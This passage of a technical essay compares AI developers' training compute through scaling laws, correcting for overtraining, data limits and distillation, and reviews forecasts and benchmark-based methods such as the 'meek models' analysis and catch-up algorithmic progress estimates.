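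The data-limited case assumes that both developers train on the same 1 trillion unique tokens and keep the usual split between model size and training tokens, so the leader makes 4.2 passes over the text and the follower 1.4. The effective-data formula uses an R* of 15, and the overfitting penalty uses Lovelace and colleagues' P of 0.023. These values give a ratio of 4.3, compared with 8.9 under the smaller P of 0.003. With the larger P, the leader would do better to train a trillion-parameter model for a single pass, which raises the ratio to 5.1.

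The distillation case assumes that the follower learns from the leader's full probabilities on all 1.4 trillion tokens, that the leader runs the teacher for free, and that Busbridge and colleagues' law holds at this scale. Under that law, distillation lowers the follower's loss as much as multiplying its compute by 1.8 would, which cuts the ratio from 10 to 5.6. If the follower gets only sampled text, the ratio should stay at 10, because there is no measured gain in pretraining loss to correct for.

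It is safer to convert a loss gain to a compute-equivalent with the scaling law that produced it before applying it to another law. Subtracting the distillation gain of about 0.03 nats directly from the follower's loss under the refitted Chinchilla law would make the gain look like a 3.3-fold increase in compute, because loss falls more slowly with compute under that law.

A developer's overtraining and its supply of text should be corrected for in one calculation, because the two corrections can interact. Suppose the leader overtrains 100-fold on the same 1 trillion unique tokens and the follower uses the optimal split. Calculating the corrections separately, with the effective-data formula for repetition, and multiplying them gives a ratio of 1.7. But the leader's run now makes 42 passes over the text, and including both effects in the formula together gives 1.3.

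### Varying the unknown inputs

The fifth step shows that the choice of training runs used to fit the law matters far more than the statistical error within one fit. In the overtraining cases, the corrected ratio depends on only two of the law's constants, α and β. Raising or lowering both by one standard error keeps the waste factor at m = 100 between 5.0 and 5.9, but using the constants that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their runs lowers it to 2.8. With those constants, the 54 in the table becomes 28, and the 1.8 becomes 3.6.

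When an analyst needs all five constants, drawing each one separately from its standard error would overstate the uncertainty, because errors in A and α, or in B and β, partly offset each other. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to 4,000 resampled versions of their data and calculated how the constants vary together, so the analyst can use those results to draw all five together.

A closed developer's m is usually the largest unknown. If each developer's m could be anywhere from 10 to 100, a tenfold compute ratio corresponds to a corrected ratio of 2.9 to 34 under the refitted law. Narrowing that range requires better information about the models, and learning one developer's token ratio would help more than a more precise scaling law.

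### The case for keeping one curve

That wide range is a good argument for the simple method. An analyst who doesn't know which developer overtrains more has no reason to move the ratio up or down. If each developer is equally likely to overtrain more, the median is still 10, and the corrections only widen the range around it. Choosing a pair of overtraining factors without evidence would make the estimate look more refined and could make it worse.

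Both developers also depart from the frontier in some of the same ways, because they face similar chip prices, read the same papers and often start from the same web pages. Part of the error therefore cancels in the ratio. The one-curve method is easy to check, since anyone can repeat it with two numbers and a calculator.

These arguments support using one curve as a central estimate for pretraining compute, with a range that reflects the unknowns. They don't support starting from raw chip counts, because the available figures suggest that a leader with many users puts a smaller share of its chips into final training runs. They also don't apply when the inputs are public. For example, comparing Llama 3 8B with a flagship model on one curve would ignore a known difference in overtraining.

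### A forecast built on one curve

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, used one curve to forecast how far small developers will lag behind large ones. Their curve is

L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^−0.155.

A "meek" developer spends a constant $1,000 per training run. A leading developer starts with the same amount in 2017 but increases its spending by a factor of 3.57 a year. Both benefit from better hardware, which multiplies computation per dollar by 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, which multiply the effect of that computation by 2.8 a year.

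At first the leading developer pulls ahead. Later, both approach the same irreducible loss, and the gap shrinks even though the ratio of their budgets keeps growing. The gap is largest after

t = ln(ln(g × i) / ln g) / (0.155 × ln i) years,

where g is the shared growth factor (1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92) and i is 3.57. That comes to 3.3 years, when the gap is about 0.20 nats. After ten years it is 0.09 nats, although the leading developer is by then spending over 300,000 times as much. With Kaplan and colleagues' flatter law of 2020, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

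Their central conclusion, that the gap in nats eventually shrinks, still holds under constant overtraining. This multiplies each developer's reducible loss by a fixed factor, so both losses still fall towards the same floor. But if 100-fold overtraining raises reducible loss by 35%, as under the refitted Chinchilla law, the gap peaks 1.5 years earlier when only the meek developer overtrains and 1.5 years later when only the leading one does.

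Shared algorithmic progress is a weaker assumption. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on later work by Gundlach and others, describes how the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM network grows with scale. A developer with a small budget would then gain less from the same discovery. If the meek developer's algorithmic gain each year is 1.67-fold, the square root of the leading developer's, the gap peaks at 0.34 nats after four years and is still 0.21 nats after ten. The gap still shrinks eventually, but much later than it would if both developers shared the same progress.

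The conclusion fails if the developers have permanently different stocks of text. Algorithmic progress keeps raising the meek developer's effective compute, so it too eventually exhausts its text. If the meek developer has 1 trillion unique tokens and the other has 10 trillion, a single pass leaves data penalties of 0.085 and 0.037 nats under the refitted law. That gap of 0.048 nats would remain however much compute the meek developer had, although repetition and better training methods could narrow it.

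Gundlach and colleagues' second forecast is for users who spend a fixed amount on running models. The gap closes much faster in this forecast because the size of model a user can effectively afford grows ninefold a year. They name distillation and overtraining among the causes. Distillation requires a large teacher model that someone has already trained, so this forecast describes how quickly a leader's abilities reach cheap models. It is not evidence that a small developer could have produced those abilities alone.

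The paper's evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the gap narrowed between the best models overall and the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. With parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the data were inconclusive, and the gap seemed constant or growing.

The curve cannot support the broader claim by Gundlach and colleagues that money may not buy a lasting advantage in capability. The gap in nats can shrink even as the compute ratio grows without limit, and the last hundredths of a nat may include rare but valuable skills. They acknowledge this, giving elementary arithmetic as an example of an ability that affects few tokens. They are also unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, synthetic data or direct competition, where a slightly stronger system may win most of the time.

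### Methods that avoid a shared curve

Another approach gives each developer an efficiency factor instead of modelling every departure from the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress this way, as a shift of the curve that relates training compute to capability. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute, but the follower's recipe needs only half as much compute as the leader's for the same result, the effective ratio is 5.

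Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, applied a similar idea to families of public models. They summarised benchmark scores by a few underlying abilities and related each ability S to compute by a straight line for each family:

S = θ × ln C + ν.

Each model family has its own slope θ and intercept ν. If two families have the same slope, the difference between their intercepts, divided by θ, is the logarithm of their relative efficiency. This calculation doesn't require knowing why one family is more efficient, so the efficiency factor covers overtraining, data quality, distillation and architecture together.

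This method is biased when the models within a family differ in overtraining. By the refitted law, Llama 3 8B used about 5 times as much compute as a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss, while Llama 3.1 405B used hardly any extra. A line fitted through the family would mix this difference with the effect of scale and come out too steep. The method also needs compute figures for several models in each family, which the leading closed developers don't publish.

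Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability without using compute at all. They fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with the formula

score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty)).

Here σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and a is a slope fitted to each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks were run on overlapping sets of models, the fit puts all the models on one scale, even those that were never tested on the same benchmark. An analyst can then compare capability with estimated training compute as a separate step. Ho and colleagues used their scale to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and found a rate higher than in earlier work but broadly consistent with it.

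The single scale does not capture some specialisation. Claude models did better than it predicts on a coding benchmark, while on GeoBench, which involves images, they did worse and Gemini models did better. The scores also include the effects of everything done after pretraining, which is a bigger problem for comparing losses. On this scale, o3 is about 16 months of frontier progress ahead of GPT-4o, although their pretraining losses are nearly equal.

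Efficiency estimates from benchmarks also depend heavily on which models an analyst compares. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached each capability level with less compute than any earlier model. It estimates that the compute needed to catch up to a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about threefold a year in the standard earlier study. At the new rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a given model after 7 to 10 months, rather than about two years at the old rate.

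A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient training with a great deal of compute, so later models could match them with less. Without those two models, the commenter expects a rate similar to the earlier estimates. Measuring a follower against an inefficient leader makes the follower look unusually efficient, so the resulting factor shouldn't be applied to a different leader.
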